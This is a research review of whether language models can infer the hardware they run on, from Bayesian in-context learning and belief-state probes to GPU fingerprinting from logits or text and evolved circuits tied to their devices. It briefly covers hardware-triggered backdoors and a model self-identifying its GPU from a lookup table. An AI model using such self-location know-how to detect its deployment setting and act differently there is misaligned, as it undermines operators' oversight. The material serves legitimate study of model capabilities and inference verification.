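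Some researchers deny that in-context learning is Bayesian. *AutoElicit* (2024) mentions a study that found that language models violate the martingale property. This property is roughly that, when the order of the data doesn't matter, a Bayesian's current prediction must equal the average of the predictions it expects to make after seeing more data. A model that violates it can still learn a lot from its prompt, but we can't assume that it weighs evidence as well as the formula implies.

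### Belief states in the activations

Predicting well doesn't show that a network represents hidden causes, since it might rely on shallow rules about recent tokens. Shai, Marzen and colleagues looked for such representations directly in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024). One of their examples is a process that emits a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and repeats. Someone who starts reading in the middle doesn't know which step comes next. Two 1s in a row reveal the position, because the second must be the random digit, so the next digit is 0. The reader's belief state is the set of probabilities they give to the hidden states of the process, updated by Bayes' rule after each token.

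The team trained a transformer on a process with three hidden states and three tokens. The belief states of an ideal predictor for this process form a fractal when plotted in a triangle. A linear map from the network's 64-dimensional activations recovered the fractal. When the researchers shuffled which belief state went with which input, the fractal disappeared.

A second process emits two random bits, followed by a bit that depends on both. It has 36 belief states, and the network represented them differently even though many imply the same prediction for the next token. Distances between its representations matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95) much more closely than distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). Shai and colleagues explain that two histories with the same next-token prediction may imply different predictions further on, so a network that discarded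 the difference would predict later tokens less accurately.

By the same logic, training does not reward a network for keeping a distinction that never changes the probability of any later token. In ordinary text, these probabilities do not depend on which chip processes the text.

These processes had at most five hidden states, and the researchers didn't test whether the networks used the representations. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026), Balcells, Lee and colleagues tested this on six ordinary open language models. They generated strings of two or three letters from 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them newly designed, and gave each language model 20,000 tokens at a time. Linear probes recovered the belief states with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. Replacing the belief state in the activations with an unrelated one made the predictions substantially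 worse, while interventions that kept the correct belief state left them about as good as before.

This is good evidence that large models can infer a hidden state they have never encountered before, but the conditions were favourable. Balcells and colleagues selected processes that the models could predict well, and the predictions took 5,000 to 10,000 tokens to settle. The activations also often contained better predictions than the final outputs, so the outputs did not fully use the information in the activations.

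### Structure from training, numbers from the prompt

*Transformers Simulate MLE for Sequence Generation in Bayesian Networks* (Cao, He and colleagues, 2025) studies a different kind of hidden structure. A Bayesian network is a diagram that shows which variables directly influence which others. Someone who knows the diagram can find the maximum likelihood estimate of a variable's probabilities by taking the earlier cases in which its direct influences had the same values as now and counting how often each outcome followed. Someone without the diagram has to match every earlier variable, which leaves far fewer cases to count.

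They proved that for any such diagram there is a two-layer transformer whose predictions come as close as desired to the maximum likelihood estimate. The first layer discards the variables that have no direct influence, and the second does the counting. The proof shows only that suitable weights exist, so they also trained six-layer transformers to see whether training would produce them. Networks trained with 100 examples per prompt performed about as well as counting with the true diagram. Those trained with only five or ten failed to learn the structure, and on one variable they did worse than counting without the diagram.

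In this design, the weights contain the diagram and the prompt supplies only the probabilities. Similarly, to infer its chip from rounding, a network would need to have learned in training which internal differences depend on the chip. It could learn this only if the chip varied during training and each example contained enough evidence to show the connection.

When more than one hypothesis fits the evidence, a trained network can favor the simpler one. Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Occam's Razor*, trained transformers on a mixture of two kinds of sequence. In order-1 sequences the next symbol depends only on the last one, and in order-3 sequences it depends on the last three. Any order-1 rule can also be written as an order-3 rule, but when the trained network saw an order-1 sequence, it used the order-1 rule.

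Bayes' rule explains this without any special preference for simplicity. For a sequence X of T tokens drawn from m symbols, the evidence for an order-s rule is approximately

log p(X|s) ≈ (how well the best order-s rule fits) − ½ mˢ(m − 1) log T.

The last term penalizes a rule for its adjustable probabilities. With three symbols and 300 tokens, the penalty is about 17 nats for order 1 and 154 for order 3. If both rules fit equally well, the simpler one scores much better. If the sequence really is order 3, the order-3 rule's advantage in fit grows in proportion to T, while the penalty grows only with log T, so the order-3 rule eventually scores better.

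Deora and colleagues also gave GPT-4 strings of bits with labels that fitted two rules equally well, copying the first bit and taking the majority of three others. GPT-4 tended to follow the simpler copying rule. But transformers trained only on order-3 sequences did not switch to the simpler order-1 rule when they saw order-1 sequences. The preference for simpler rules seems to depend on seeing both kinds of task in training, so we can't count on a network to prefer the simpler of two hypotheses about its serving stack if its training never distinguished them.

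### What later training does to the information

Developers usually train a model further after pretraining, and the new objective may not depend on some of what the model has learned to track. *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens to this information. The researchers pretrained small networks on hidden Markov models whose hidden state had two parts, then trained them further with an objective that depended on only one part.

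The ignored part mostly survived. In transformers trained without weight decay (which shrinks weights), the portion that affects the next token stayed at least 90% as decodable as before. Whether the network still used it depended on how it was trained. After supervised fine-tuning, in which the network imitates example answers, the information was 98% as decodable as before, but its effect on decisions had fallen to 15% of the original level. Reinforcement learning kept the effect if it included a large enough penalty for moving away from the original model. Li and colleagues note that most current recipes set this penalty to zero. They could erase information almost completely only by training ten times as long with strong weight decay, and this removed only distinctions that helped with neither the objective nor the next token.

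So if a model had somehow learned to track its serving stack, further training that ignored the stack might stop the model from using that information without removing it from the weights. Rounding differences are harder to remove than anything stored in the weights, because the chip produces them in every forward pass. Training can only make the network less sensitive to them.

### Combining facts from training

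A model that has learned that Alice lives in Paris may infer that she speaks French, which is an example of out-of-context reasoning. *Generalization or Hallucination?* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) offers a theory of how this happens, based on a transformer with a single layer of attention, the step that combines information from different tokens.

In their training data, some people appear with both a city and a language, and others only with a city. The test is whether the network can supply the missing languages. Its score for an answer a, given a subject s and a relation r such as "speaks", is

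W(a, s) + W(a, r),

where W is a matrix of learned numbers. In a standard transformer W is the product of two smaller pieces, the output matrix and the value matrix, and training adjusts each separately. Theorists often merge the two into one matrix to simplify their proofs. The merged version can represent exactly the same functions, and both versions fitted the training data perfectly. But only the factorized version, with separate matrices, supplied the missing languages.

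This happens because many matrices fit the training data, and gradient descent (the usual method of adjusting weights in small steps) tends to find different ones in the two versions. It tends to find a matrix with a small Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries) in the merged version, and one with a small nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) in the factorized version. A matrix with a small nuclear norm tends to be built from a few shared patterns.

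As a simplified example, suppose company L makes models A and B, and the training text describes only A as running on TPUs.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Made by L | 1 | 1 |
| Runs on TPUs | 1 | ? |

Filling the gap with 0 gives a Frobenius norm of √3 ≈ 1.73, and filling it with 1 gives 2, so the merged version is biased toward 0. The nuclear norm is √5 ≈ 2.24 with 0 and 2 with 1, so the factorized version is biased toward 1. With a 1 in the gap, the two columns are identical and a single pattern describes the whole table. The network then treats model B as running on TPUs, although its training data didn't include this.

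In the full theory, the correct answer beats each wrong one by at least √(m_train/m_test) or 1, whichever is smaller. m_train is the number of subjects in each group that appear with both facts, and m_test is the number that appear with only one. With one complete subject for every three incomplete ones, the margin is at least about 0.58, compared with at least 1 on the training data. The margin stays above zero however small the ratio is, so a few complete subjects can be enough.

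This mechanism doesn't check whether the first fact is a reason for the second. If everyone from Paris in the training data happens to program in Java, the network will infer that another Parisian does too. The table has the same weakness, since L may have moved to GPUs before it released model B.

Huang and colleagues looked for both effects in five open language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on made-up names, only a fifth of which appeared with both facts, then ranked ten candidate answers by the probability the model gave them, with 0 as the top rank. For real pairs of cities and languages, the correct answer had an average rank between 0 and 0.13. For arbitrary pairs, such as a sport with a type of music, the averages ranged from 0.15 to 4.55. Ranking the five candidates of the right type first, in random order, would give an average of 2. Seventeen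 of the 20 results for arbitrary pairs were better than that, though a few only narrowly, so false associations form easily but less reliably than true ones.

The theory leaves out much of what a real model would need. It covers one simplified attention layer, and the main proof holds the attention pattern fixed. The questions it covers also always name their subject, but a model asked "Which chip do you run on?" first has to connect "you" with a particular model in its training data, which is the problem of self-location.

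### What this predicts about hardware

The loss identity and these theories suggest how a model with ordinary pretraining should behave, though this is again our own inference. Its answers about its chip should follow the associations in its training text and the clues in its prompt. If an operator moves the model to different hardware without telling it, its answers shouldn't change to match the new hardware. It should be better at inferring settings that leave visible marks in text, such as temperature, and should do about as well with another model's text as with its own.

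A model could do better if it were trained on several kinds of chip, with correct labels or with rewards that depend on speed. It might still fail on a chip absent from its training, as the transformers that Xie and colleagues trained failed on new concepts.

None of this gives a numerical limit for a large model. A saving of zero means training doesn't reward the ability, but the ability could still appear as a by-product. Rubin and colleagues' probe could partly locate a disturbance even in an untrained network, so differences between chips might be decodable from a network's activations even if those differences were never useful to it.

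Newer theory has not yet filled this gap. In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) prove that, for a family of artificial tasks, a few coordinates can describe how an attention model learns, in place of millions of weights. They call this a step towards a predictive theory, and it doesn't extend to training a full language model. Balcells and colleagues' R² values come from real language models, but they measure how well a probe can recover hidden states that shape the text in the prompt. A chip's rounding errors don't shape that text, so these values don't show how accurately the same models could identify a chip.

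## What outside observers can tell about the hardware from a model's outputs

Rounding differences can let an outsider with the right equipment identify the machine that produced a model's answer. Researchers first did this using the exact numbers a network outputs, and more recently using only its text.

### Why two machines give different numbers

A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation, such as multiplying two matrices, on a particular kind of chip. Software libraries contain several kernels for the same operation and pick one that suits the chip and the sizes of the matrices. The kernels all do the same mathematics, but they may group the additions differently and so round differently.

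In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) compute the squared Frobenius norm of a 100 × 100 matrix whose entries are all 0.01. Each squared entry is 0.0001, and there are 10,000 of them, so the exact answer is 1. An NVIDIA A100 gives 0.99999994 and an H100 gives 0.99999905. The A100's result is the closest 32-bit floating-point number below 1, and the H100's is sixteen steps below 1. Möller and colleagues explain that the software selects different kernels for the two GPUs because their features differ.

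Neither result is random. In a test from *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a GPU multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times and gave identical bits every time. But even the same machine can give different numbers if its software uses auto-tuning, which *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) describes. The software times several kernels just before it runs the network and keeps the fastest, which may be a different kernel the next time.

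### What batch size changes

Language models can give varying answers because the number of requests in the batch varies. Many people instead attribute the variation to a GPU's cores finishing their work in an unpredictable order, but *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that a language model's forward pass normally contains no kernels whose results depend on that order. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) also describes such kernels as uncommon.

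Suppose a kernel must add 4,096 products to get each number in its result. When the batch has hundreds of requests, each core can compute whole sums. With a single request, that would leave many cores idle, so a fast kernel splits each sum among several cores and then combines the partial sums. Splitting a sum changes the order of the additions, which can change the result. In one demonstration from the Thinking Machines post, a GPU multiplied the first row of a matrix alone and then together with the other 2,047 rows. The results for the first row differed by up to 1,669, in sums of products as large as a million each.

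*DiFR* (2025) also mentions that in models that route tokens to experts, other people's requests can affect which expert handles a given token, because an expert may have room for only a limited number of tokens. Using a different expert changes the computation much more than adding numbers in a different order does.

*CoRun* (2026) defines a kernel as batch-invariant if a request gets the same output whichever other requests share the batch and wherever it sits among them. Such kernels usually achieve this by keeping the order of additions the same for every batch size. According to notes on *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Thinking Machines sent the same prompt 1,000 times and got 80 different outputs with the default kernels and one with its batch-invariant kernels.

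LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes the addition of batch-invariant kernels to SGLang, a widely used open-source inference engine. These kernels can be slow. In an example from *LLM-42* (2026), a server handled 11 requests at 931 tokens per second, but when one of them required deterministic output, the whole batch had to use the batch-invariant kernels and the speed fell to about 415 tokens per second. *LLM-42* suggests that this slowdown may be why operators mostly use deterministic inference for debugging and verification.

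Batch load makes a chip harder to identify from a model's outputs, because it changes the same last digits that the chip does. Batch-invariant kernels remove the effect of batch load but leave the differences between chips. According to *DiFR*, these kernels should give identical results only if the model, the implementation and the device all stay the same. An operator that installs them to give customers reproducible answers might therefore also make its chips easier to tell apart.

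### Nine processors and three image classifiers

Schlögl, Kupek and Böhme (2021), in *Forensicability of Deep Neural Network Inference Pipelines*, borrowed the idea of hardware identification from media forensics, where analysts can trace a photograph to a particular camera by the camera's characteristic noise. They ran three image classifiers on nine machines with ordinary processors (CPUs), three of their own and six rented from Google and Amazon, all using the same version of the same software.

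They then sorted the machines into equivalence classes. Outputs from the smallest classifier, which reads handwritten digits, separated the nine machines into four classes, and outputs from each of the two deeper ones separated them into six. Two Intel Skylake processors, one Google's and one Amazon's, gave identical results. Amazon did not disclose the processor generation of another machine, but that machine's outputs matched those of Google's Broadwell processor for all three classifiers, which suggests that it may also have used a Broadwell.

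The classes depend on the network as well as the machine. When Schlögl and colleagues replaced the digit classifier with a simpler network without convolutions (layers that slide a small filter across the image), all nine machines agreed. With two convolutional layers, even untrained ones, some machines differed from the rest. Two machines that agree on one network may therefore differ on another. Similarly, Möller and colleagues found that an A100 and a virtualised share of an A100 gave bit-identical results on one image classifier but not on others.

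Schlögl and colleagues list several possible causes besides the order of additions, such as fast approximate arithmetic and registers of different sizes. To test these, they used a version of the software that writes a plan of the computation before executing it. They generated a plan on each of three machines and ran every plan on all three. Each plan gave the same results on every machine, but plans from different machines could give different results even when run on the same one. In this test, the traces came from how the software planned for each processor, not from differences in the processors' arithmetic units. An analyst who saw only the output would therefore identify the machine that generated the plan, even if the plan had run on another.

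These methods require the exact output numbers. A service that returns only a label, such as "4" or "9", hides small differences unless two labels are almost tied. Schlögl and colleagues therefore made boundary samples, which are images altered so that the top two labels have nearly equal scores. Their procedure nudges an image towards another label, takes smaller steps as the scores converge, and reverses direction if the label changes. It stops when the scores differ by less than 10⁻⁸, or after 300 steps. For one altered digit, the classifier scored 9 higher than 4 by about one part in a million on an Intel machine, but scored 4 higher on an AMD machine. In tests of 100 boundary samples per classifier, the label differed between machines for 48% of the digit classifier's samples, but for only 12% and 3% of the samples for the two deeper classifiers.

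In *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2027) apply a related method to medical models. They show an abdominal CT scan that a model labels correctly on one GPU but labels as a chest X-ray on two. They searched for slightly altered images that a model would get right on one GPU and wrong on several, and succeeded for 21% to 43% of the images with vision-only models and 32% to 98% with models that also handle text. Moving to several GPUs can also change the precision and the kernels, so these rates don't measure the effect of the chip alone.

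### Identifying GPUs from logits

Zhang, Foerster and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware and Software Platform Inference*, extended this work to GPUs and language models. Their motivation was that a customer who pays for a model on an H100 can't check whether the provider is using a cheaper chip. They tried two methods.

Their border inputs are boundary samples made for a particular pair of machines, H and H′. Say that machine H gives the input X the label y and H′ gives it the label y′. The analyst changes X in small steps to increase

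L = CE(F_H(X), y′) + CE(F_H′(X), y),

where F_H(X) is the output of machine H, and CE (cross-entropy) is large when a machine gives a low probability to the label in question. Increasing L drives each machine away from the other's label until the two disagree. After that, the analyst needs only the label that an unknown machine returns. To separate N platforms this way, the analyst has to consider N(N − 1)/2 pairs, which is 120 for 16 platforms.

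The method based on logit distributions doesn't require special inputs. The analyst collects logits from each known platform and trains a support vector machine, a simple kind of classifier, to recognise which platform produced them. Zhang and colleagues split each 32-bit logit into its sign, exponent and fraction and gave these to the classifier as three whole numbers, which exposes patterns in the last digits. They asked language models for lists of random words, because the top candidates for the next token then have similar scores. For each platform they sent 256 prompts and recorded the 256 highest logits for every generated token.

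Border inputs worked for image classifiers. They always distinguished different number formats on the same GPU, and usually distinguished different GPUs. They didn't suit language models, because text can't change in arbitrarily small steps and searching for them takes a lot of memory. Logit distributions worked for both image classifiers and language models. The table shows results for language models whose weights the analyst knows.

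| What the classifier had to identify | Options | Chance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 or A6000 | 2 | 50% | 100% |
| GPU (A100, A6000 or L40S), number format and attention kernel | 18 | 5.6% | 83.9% |
| GPU (A40 or L40), number format, attention kernel and division of work among GPUs | 16 | 6.3% | 99.1% |
| A40 or L40, with any of that software | 2 | 50% | 98.5% |
| GPU (AMD MI300X, or NVIDIA H100, L40 or A40) and number format | 8 | 12.5% | 97.3% |
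| Chip (Amazon Inferentia, AMD MI300X or NVIDIA H100) and number format | 6 | 16.7% | 96.4% |

In the 18-way test, the classifier was right every time for the nine options that used BF16, but only 64% to 74% of the time for the nine that used FP16. Both are 16-bit formats, but BF16 keeps fewer significant digits, so its rounding errors are larger, which may make them easier to recognise. The 98.5% result is the best evidence that the signal can identify a GPU even when the software varies, although the classifier had already seen every combination. In the last two tests, the chips also differed in their software or in how many of them shared the work, which probably helped the classifier.

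Neither method could distinguish two NVIDIA cards, the RTX 8000 and the RTX 2080 Ti. The cards support the same set of features and have similar numbers of tensor cores, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that they belong to the same equivalence class. But the comparison used image classifiers, and as the A100 example shows, the cards might be distinguishable with another network. Zhang and colleagues also found no difference between versions of CUDA, NVIDIA's software platform for GPUs, on an RTX 8000. The analyst has to match the server's batch size, because changing it alters the logits considerably.

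An analyst who doesn't know the weights can't run the same model on reference machines. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained classifiers on some models and tested them on others. For language models, the classifiers identified which of four number formats was in use with 22.7% to 60.3% accuracy, where guessing would give 25%. The researchers describe their results with unknown weights as up to three times better than chance. But all these tests were about the number format, not the chip, so they don't show whether anyone can identify a GPU from the logits of an unfamiliar model.

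### Identifying the serving stack from text alone

Chat services usually return text without logits. Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues (2026) used only that text in *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models*. They built 30 serving systems from four inference engines, six attention backends (the software that computes attention) and three NVIDIA GPUs (the H100, A100 and L4). They ran three open models of about 3 to 7 billion parameters on these systems.

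Small numerical differences can change a model's output when two tokens have similar probabilities. One prompt asked for a "Yes" or "No" answer to whether England lost a game in the 1966 World Cup. On an A100 with one combination of software, a model gave "Yes" a probability of 0.38. On an H100 with a different attention backend, "Yes" and "No" were tied at 0.50. With a different engine on the H100, "Yes" rose to 0.56, so the answer at temperature zero changed. In longer outputs, one changed token can change many later ones. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that rounding differences in a reasoning model's early tokens can lead to a different chain of thought and affect its accuracy.

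Wimbauer and colleagues wrote prompts that stress different stages of the computation: 5,000 yes-or-no questions, 1,700 passages with a rare string of characters to recall, 150 long texts with a number to find, and 100 requests to repeat something 100 times. They turned each response into a score, such as whether it contained the right string, and trained separate classifiers to identify the engine, the attention backend and the GPU. The table gives the average accuracy over the three models.

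| Component | Chance | Temperature 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference engine | 25% | 100% | 80% | 76% | 76% |
| Attention backend | 17% | 100% | 71% | 58% | 46% |
| GPU | 33% | 100% | 78% | 59% | 58% |

The perfect scores at temperature zero are not very surprising, because each system gives the same answer to a prompt every time under these conditions and the classifier has already seen the answers of all 30 systems. It only has to find the matching set, as Wimbauer and colleagues acknowledge. It is more informative that as few as 113 prompts were enough to identify all three components. The engine took about 10 prompts, while the GPU and the attention backend took close to 100.

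Above temperature zero, random sampling hides much of the signal. To compensate, the researchers collected 768 responses per prompt for training and 50 for each identification, though the benefit levelled off after 10 to 20. At temperature 0.3, the classifier identified the GPU with 98% accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B but only 65% for Qwen3-4B. Training the classifier at the wrong temperature reduced GPU accuracy to between 34% and 42%, barely better than guessing.

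Changing the batch size reduced accuracy less. Classifiers trained on batches of 32, 64 and 128 still identified the GPU in batches of 256, with 97%, 85% or 68% accuracy depending on the model. This seems to conflict with Zhang and colleagues' finding that the batch size must match. A likely explanation is that Zhang and colleagues examined the exact digits of the logits, which almost any change alters, while Wimbauer and colleagues looked only at changes large enough to alter the text, and trained on several batch sizes at once.

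The method doesn't require logits, but the analyst must know the model and its system prompt (the operator's instructions) and must have built reference systems with the candidate components. Wimbauer and colleagues say that this is infeasible for the proprietary systems of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An operator can also make identification harder by limiting how many prompts a customer may send, or by adding noise, which would change some otherwise stable answers.

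### What remains detectable on different hardware

*How a bug of AI hardware may become a feature for AI governance*, a note from December 2025, considers the case where an analyst doesn't have the same kind of chip as the operator. It is meant to help inspectors check what an untrusted data centre has been computing. The inspector reruns the claimed computation and compares the results. The note is based on experiments with dozens of setups, nearly all of which gave bit-identical results as long as the settings stayed fixed.

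An inspector with identical hardware can detect any setting that changes the numbers the model computes. These settings include the attention algorithm, the quantization method, how individual matrices are split across GPUs, and the batch size while the model generates tokens one by one. The inspector can also detect a new CUDA version if it brings updated kernels. Zhang and colleagues saw no difference between the CUDA versions they compared, possibly because the kernels were the same.

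Some changes, such as giving different layers of the network to different GPUs, can't be detected from the outputs even on identical hardware. The batch size also made no difference while the model was reading the prompt. A prompt usually contains many tokens that the GPU can process together, so every core probably has enough work without splitting sums.

When the server runs on different hardware from the reference, an observer can still detect only the attention algorithm and the quantization method, because rounding differences between the chips hide any change in the order of additions. This also makes the chip harder to identify. An observer who sees a small deviation from the reference result may be unable to tell whether the server has a different GPU or the same GPU with a different batch size. To tell which, the observer needs reference results for both.

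### The analyst's position and the network's

The analysts found the chip's trace in the logits, which the network's forward pass computes. So for serving stacks that they could tell apart, the forward pass contains information about the stack, though the network may not be able to extract it. For example, rounding can change a model's answer to a question about the World Cup, but only when "Yes" and "No" are nearly tied, and neither answer identifies a GPU.

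Zhang and colleagues' classifier was trained on logits labeled with the names of the GPUs. A deployed model normally has no such labels and never receives another machine's results for the same prompt. It doesn't receive its own logits as input either. Its later layers receive the rounded results of earlier ones, but they process them with the same limited precision. It may therefore be hard for those layers to isolate the last few bits, which the classifier received as part of a separate whole number.

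A model can read its own answers, so it could try the text-based method on itself by answering the 113 questions at temperature zero and comparing its answers with a table of what each system produces. It is unlikely to have learned that table from ordinary training data. The answers depend on the exact weights, so nobody can compile the table until training is over, and training the model on the table would change the weights and perhaps the answers. If somebody put the table in the prompt, the model might name its GPU correctly, but so could anyone else who had the table and the same answers.

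## Circuits and networks trained on one physical device

Training rewards a network for tracking its hardware only if the hardware affects the loss. For a language model on ordinary chips, that effect is close to zero. It is much larger when engineers run the optimisation on a physical device and score the device's actual behaviour. The result often depends on quirks of the device that nobody meant to use.

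A system is adapted to its device if optimisation chose settings that suit that device's physical properties, so that it works less well on another. Saying that a system represents a fact about its device is a stronger claim, because the system must have an internal state that changes when the fact changes, and must use that state to respond appropriately. A shoe that has moulded to one person's foot is adapted to that foot, but nothing in the shoe registers whose foot is inside. Swapping the device helps to separate the two claims, because a system that is merely adapted gets worse, while one that represents which device it is on could adjust without further training.

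### Thompson's tone discriminator

An early example is Adrian Thompson's *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (1996). Thompson, at the University of Sussex, wanted a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. He used a field-programmable gate array, a chip with logic cells that software can reconnect at any time. He restricted the circuit to a 10 × 10 corner of the chip and gave it no clock and no external parts. The waves' periods are about 100,000 times longer than the few nanoseconds a signal takes to cross a cell, and many people thought the task was impossible.

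A string of 1,800 bits determined what each of the 100 cells did and where its inputs came from. Thompson started with 50 random strings. His software loaded each one onto the real chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone, and scored the string by how much the average output voltage differed between the tones. It copied the best string unchanged into the next generation and made the other 49 by recombining and mutating strings, choosing higher-scoring ones more often. After about 4,100 generations, the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope.

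Each cell consists of transistors whose voltages vary continuously, though designers normally treat it as a logic gate that outputs 0 or 1. Thompson scored each circuit only on its final output, so the search could also use circuits whose cells didn't behave as logic gates.

To find out which cells mattered, he fixed the outputs of as many as he could without harming performance, which left thirty-two. Some of these had no connected path to the circuit's output, yet fixing them made the circuit worse. Fixing one of them severely harmed performance, although the fixed value didn't go to any other cell. He suggested that these cells might influence their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

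The chip's case stayed within 5 degrees of 31.2 °C during the run, and the circuit worked perfectly over that range. Thompson then heated it to 43.0 °C with a light bulb, and cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the windows on a cool evening. The output for the 10 kHz tone sometimes dropped to 0 volts when the chip was hot, and the output for the 1 kHz tone sometimes jumped to 5 volts when it was cold. The circuit's only time reference was the speed of its own components, which depends on temperature.

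Every chip has slightly different delays and capacitances, so Thompson also wondered whether the circuit would work on another chip of the same model. As a test, he loaded the final population into a different corner of the same chip. The previously best string lost about 7% of its score. Another string came within 0.1% of perfect, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance.

This is good evidence of adaptation, but not that the circuit represented its location or temperature. Its output does carry information about temperature. For tones between about 1.6 and 4.5 kHz, the output alternates between 0 and 5 volts, and the proportion of time at each voltage changes with temperature, so someone who knew the tone's frequency could use the circuit as a thermometer. But warming the chip affects the output in the same way as lowering the tone, and the circuit does nothing to separate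 the two. A circuit that represented its temperature could have corrected for it. Thompson's circuit does represent the frequency of the tone, at least by the definition above, since the frequency varied during the run and determined the correct output.

### An oscillator experiment that produced a radio

Thompson's circuit depended on the chip, while *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes circuits that depended on the room they were in. Layzell had built a board on which software could connect components through a grid of switches. He used it to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that generates its own steady signal, with a target frequency of 25 kHz. Engineers usually set the frequency with a capacitor, but he supplied ten transistors and no capacitors.

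Networks of transistors are very unlikely to oscillate by chance, so Layzell also rewarded any strong output, even noise, to get the search started. Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. These oscillators were adapted to their particular parts. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30%.

Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. Their outputs were weak and fluctuated rapidly in frequency. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits seemed to be amplifying radio signals from nearby PCs, which were stable enough over each 2-millisecond measurement to earn a good score. The metal tracks on the circuit board acted as an aerial. Such a receiver also needs an input that draws almost no current, and an open switch on the board provided one.

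Other circuits relied on laboratory equipment. Some stopped working when the experimenters unplugged the oscilloscope measuring their output, because current had been flowing through it to ground. Some oscillators stopped when somebody disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench. One of these started again when the software reloaded it, whether the iron was on or off, but not if the switches were set in a different order. Bird and Layzell think this oscillator relied on an initial condition, such as a stored charge, that only the original order produced.

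Bird and Layzell call their evolved radio "epistemically autonomous", meaning that no experimenter had specified which channels of information it could use. That seems right, since nobody gave the circuit a radio input. They also write of the radio's "knowledge of" the world, which seems too strong. The search rewarded strong signals near 25 kHz, and a circuit could produce one by amplifying a signal from outside. It was never rewarded for responding differently depending on whether a PC was on.

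A state that reliably varies with a fact carries information about it, whether or not the system can use that information. If this were enough for the state to represent the fact, the radio's output would represent the PCs, but the output of Thompson's circuit would also represent the temperature, and the last digits of a GPU's sums would represent the GPU.

Thompson and Layzell could get these effects because their searches rewired the hardware itself. Training a digital network changes only the numbers that a chip multiplies, and digital logic ignores small differences in voltage. Chips still differ in how they round numbers, and Möller and colleagues have deliberately altered image classifiers so that some of their predictions depend on which GPU runs them. This doesn't show that the classifiers can tell which GPU they are on. In *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (2024),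 Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues tie a model to its device using separate software. The software measures the device and uses the result as a key to decode the weights, so the network itself doesn't detect anything.

### Training with the hardware in the loop

A physical neural network computes with signals such as light, current or vibration instead of digital numbers. It may be faster and use less energy than a digital chip. But no two devices are quite alike, and weights that work in a simulation often fail on the real device. Engineers can avoid this by including the device in the training.

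Wright, Onodera and colleagues (2021), in *Deep physical neural networks enabled by a backpropagation algorithm*, introduced a method of this kind called physics-aware training. The experimenter sends an input and the current settings θ into the device and measures its output y. Software compares y with the intended output to get the loss L. It then needs to know how y would change if the settings changed, which it estimates from a digital model m of the device. The update is

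θ_new = θ − r (∂m/∂θ)ᵀ (∂L/∂y),

where r is a small step size. The error comes from the real device, and the digital model only helps to choose the direction of the correction. If the model is slightly wrong, the next measurement still shows the true error.

Wright and colleagues built a system that identified spoken vowels using five successive passes of laser pulses through a crystal. With physics-aware training, it was right 93% of the time. When they trained it entirely in simulation and then copied the settings to the equipment, its accuracy never rose above about 40%. Their simulation was very accurate, but its small errors compounded from one layer to the next. Physics-aware training also worked with a vibrating metal plate, which classified 87% of handwritten digits correctly.

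Physics-aware training still needs a reasonably accurate digital model of the device. Xu, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Perfecting Imperfect Physical Neural Networks with Transferable Robustness using Sharpness-Aware Training*, simulated an optical network with large manufacturing errors. Physics-aware training with a model that ignored these errors reached 67.7% accuracy on handwritten digits, slightly worse than training without the device (69.1%). Adding learned corrections to the model raised accuracy to 92.3%.

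Training on a circuit can also improve the accuracy of weights copied from software. In *The Reciprocal tau-Cell* (2026), weights trained in software had a median accuracy of 76.7% across ten randomly mismatched circuits. The four worst circuits scored between 53% and 63%, and further training on each of them raised accuracy to between 88% and 96%.

### The cost of moving to another device

*Multi-Level Resistive Synapses for On-Chip Neural Networks* (2026) describes the learned weights as compensating for a chip's fixed flaws, such as errors in gain (how much the chip amplifies a signal). Suppose a device should multiply a signal by 1 but has a gain of 1.1. Training on this device will produce a weight of about 0.91, because 0.91 × 1.1 ≈ 1. If someone copies this weight to a device with a gain of 0.9, the signal is multiplied by about 0.82, an error of 18%, compared with 10% for an uncorrected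 weight of 1.

Bashir, Behera and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-chip transfer in quantum photonic neural networks*, derive a general version of this for small manufacturing errors. Let E be the average squared error when real chips use settings designed for a perfect chip, and let f be the fraction of it that adjusting the settings can remove. After training on one chip,

error on that chip ≈ (1 − f)E,
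error on other chips ≈ (1 + f)E.

The correction increases the average error on other chips by as much as it reduces the error on its own chip. If the correction is perfect (f = 1), the squared error on other chips doubles, because each has its own flaws plus a correction for another chip's flaws. In simulations, the gap between the training chip and the others was 97% of the predicted size at a quarter of the largest variability tested, and 72% at the largest.

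Squared error doesn't directly measure how many inputs a network misclassifies, so the table shows the classification accuracy of the networks in Xu et al. and Bashir et al. All of these results come from simulations.

| Network and task | Training | On its own device | On other devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optical, handwritten digits (Xu and colleagues) | One device in the loop | 92.3% | 58.6% |
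| Same | Same, with sharpness-aware training | 96.1% | 95.2% |
| Quantum optical, genuine or forged banknotes (Bashir and colleagues), small variability | One chip | at least 99.9% | over 99.5% |
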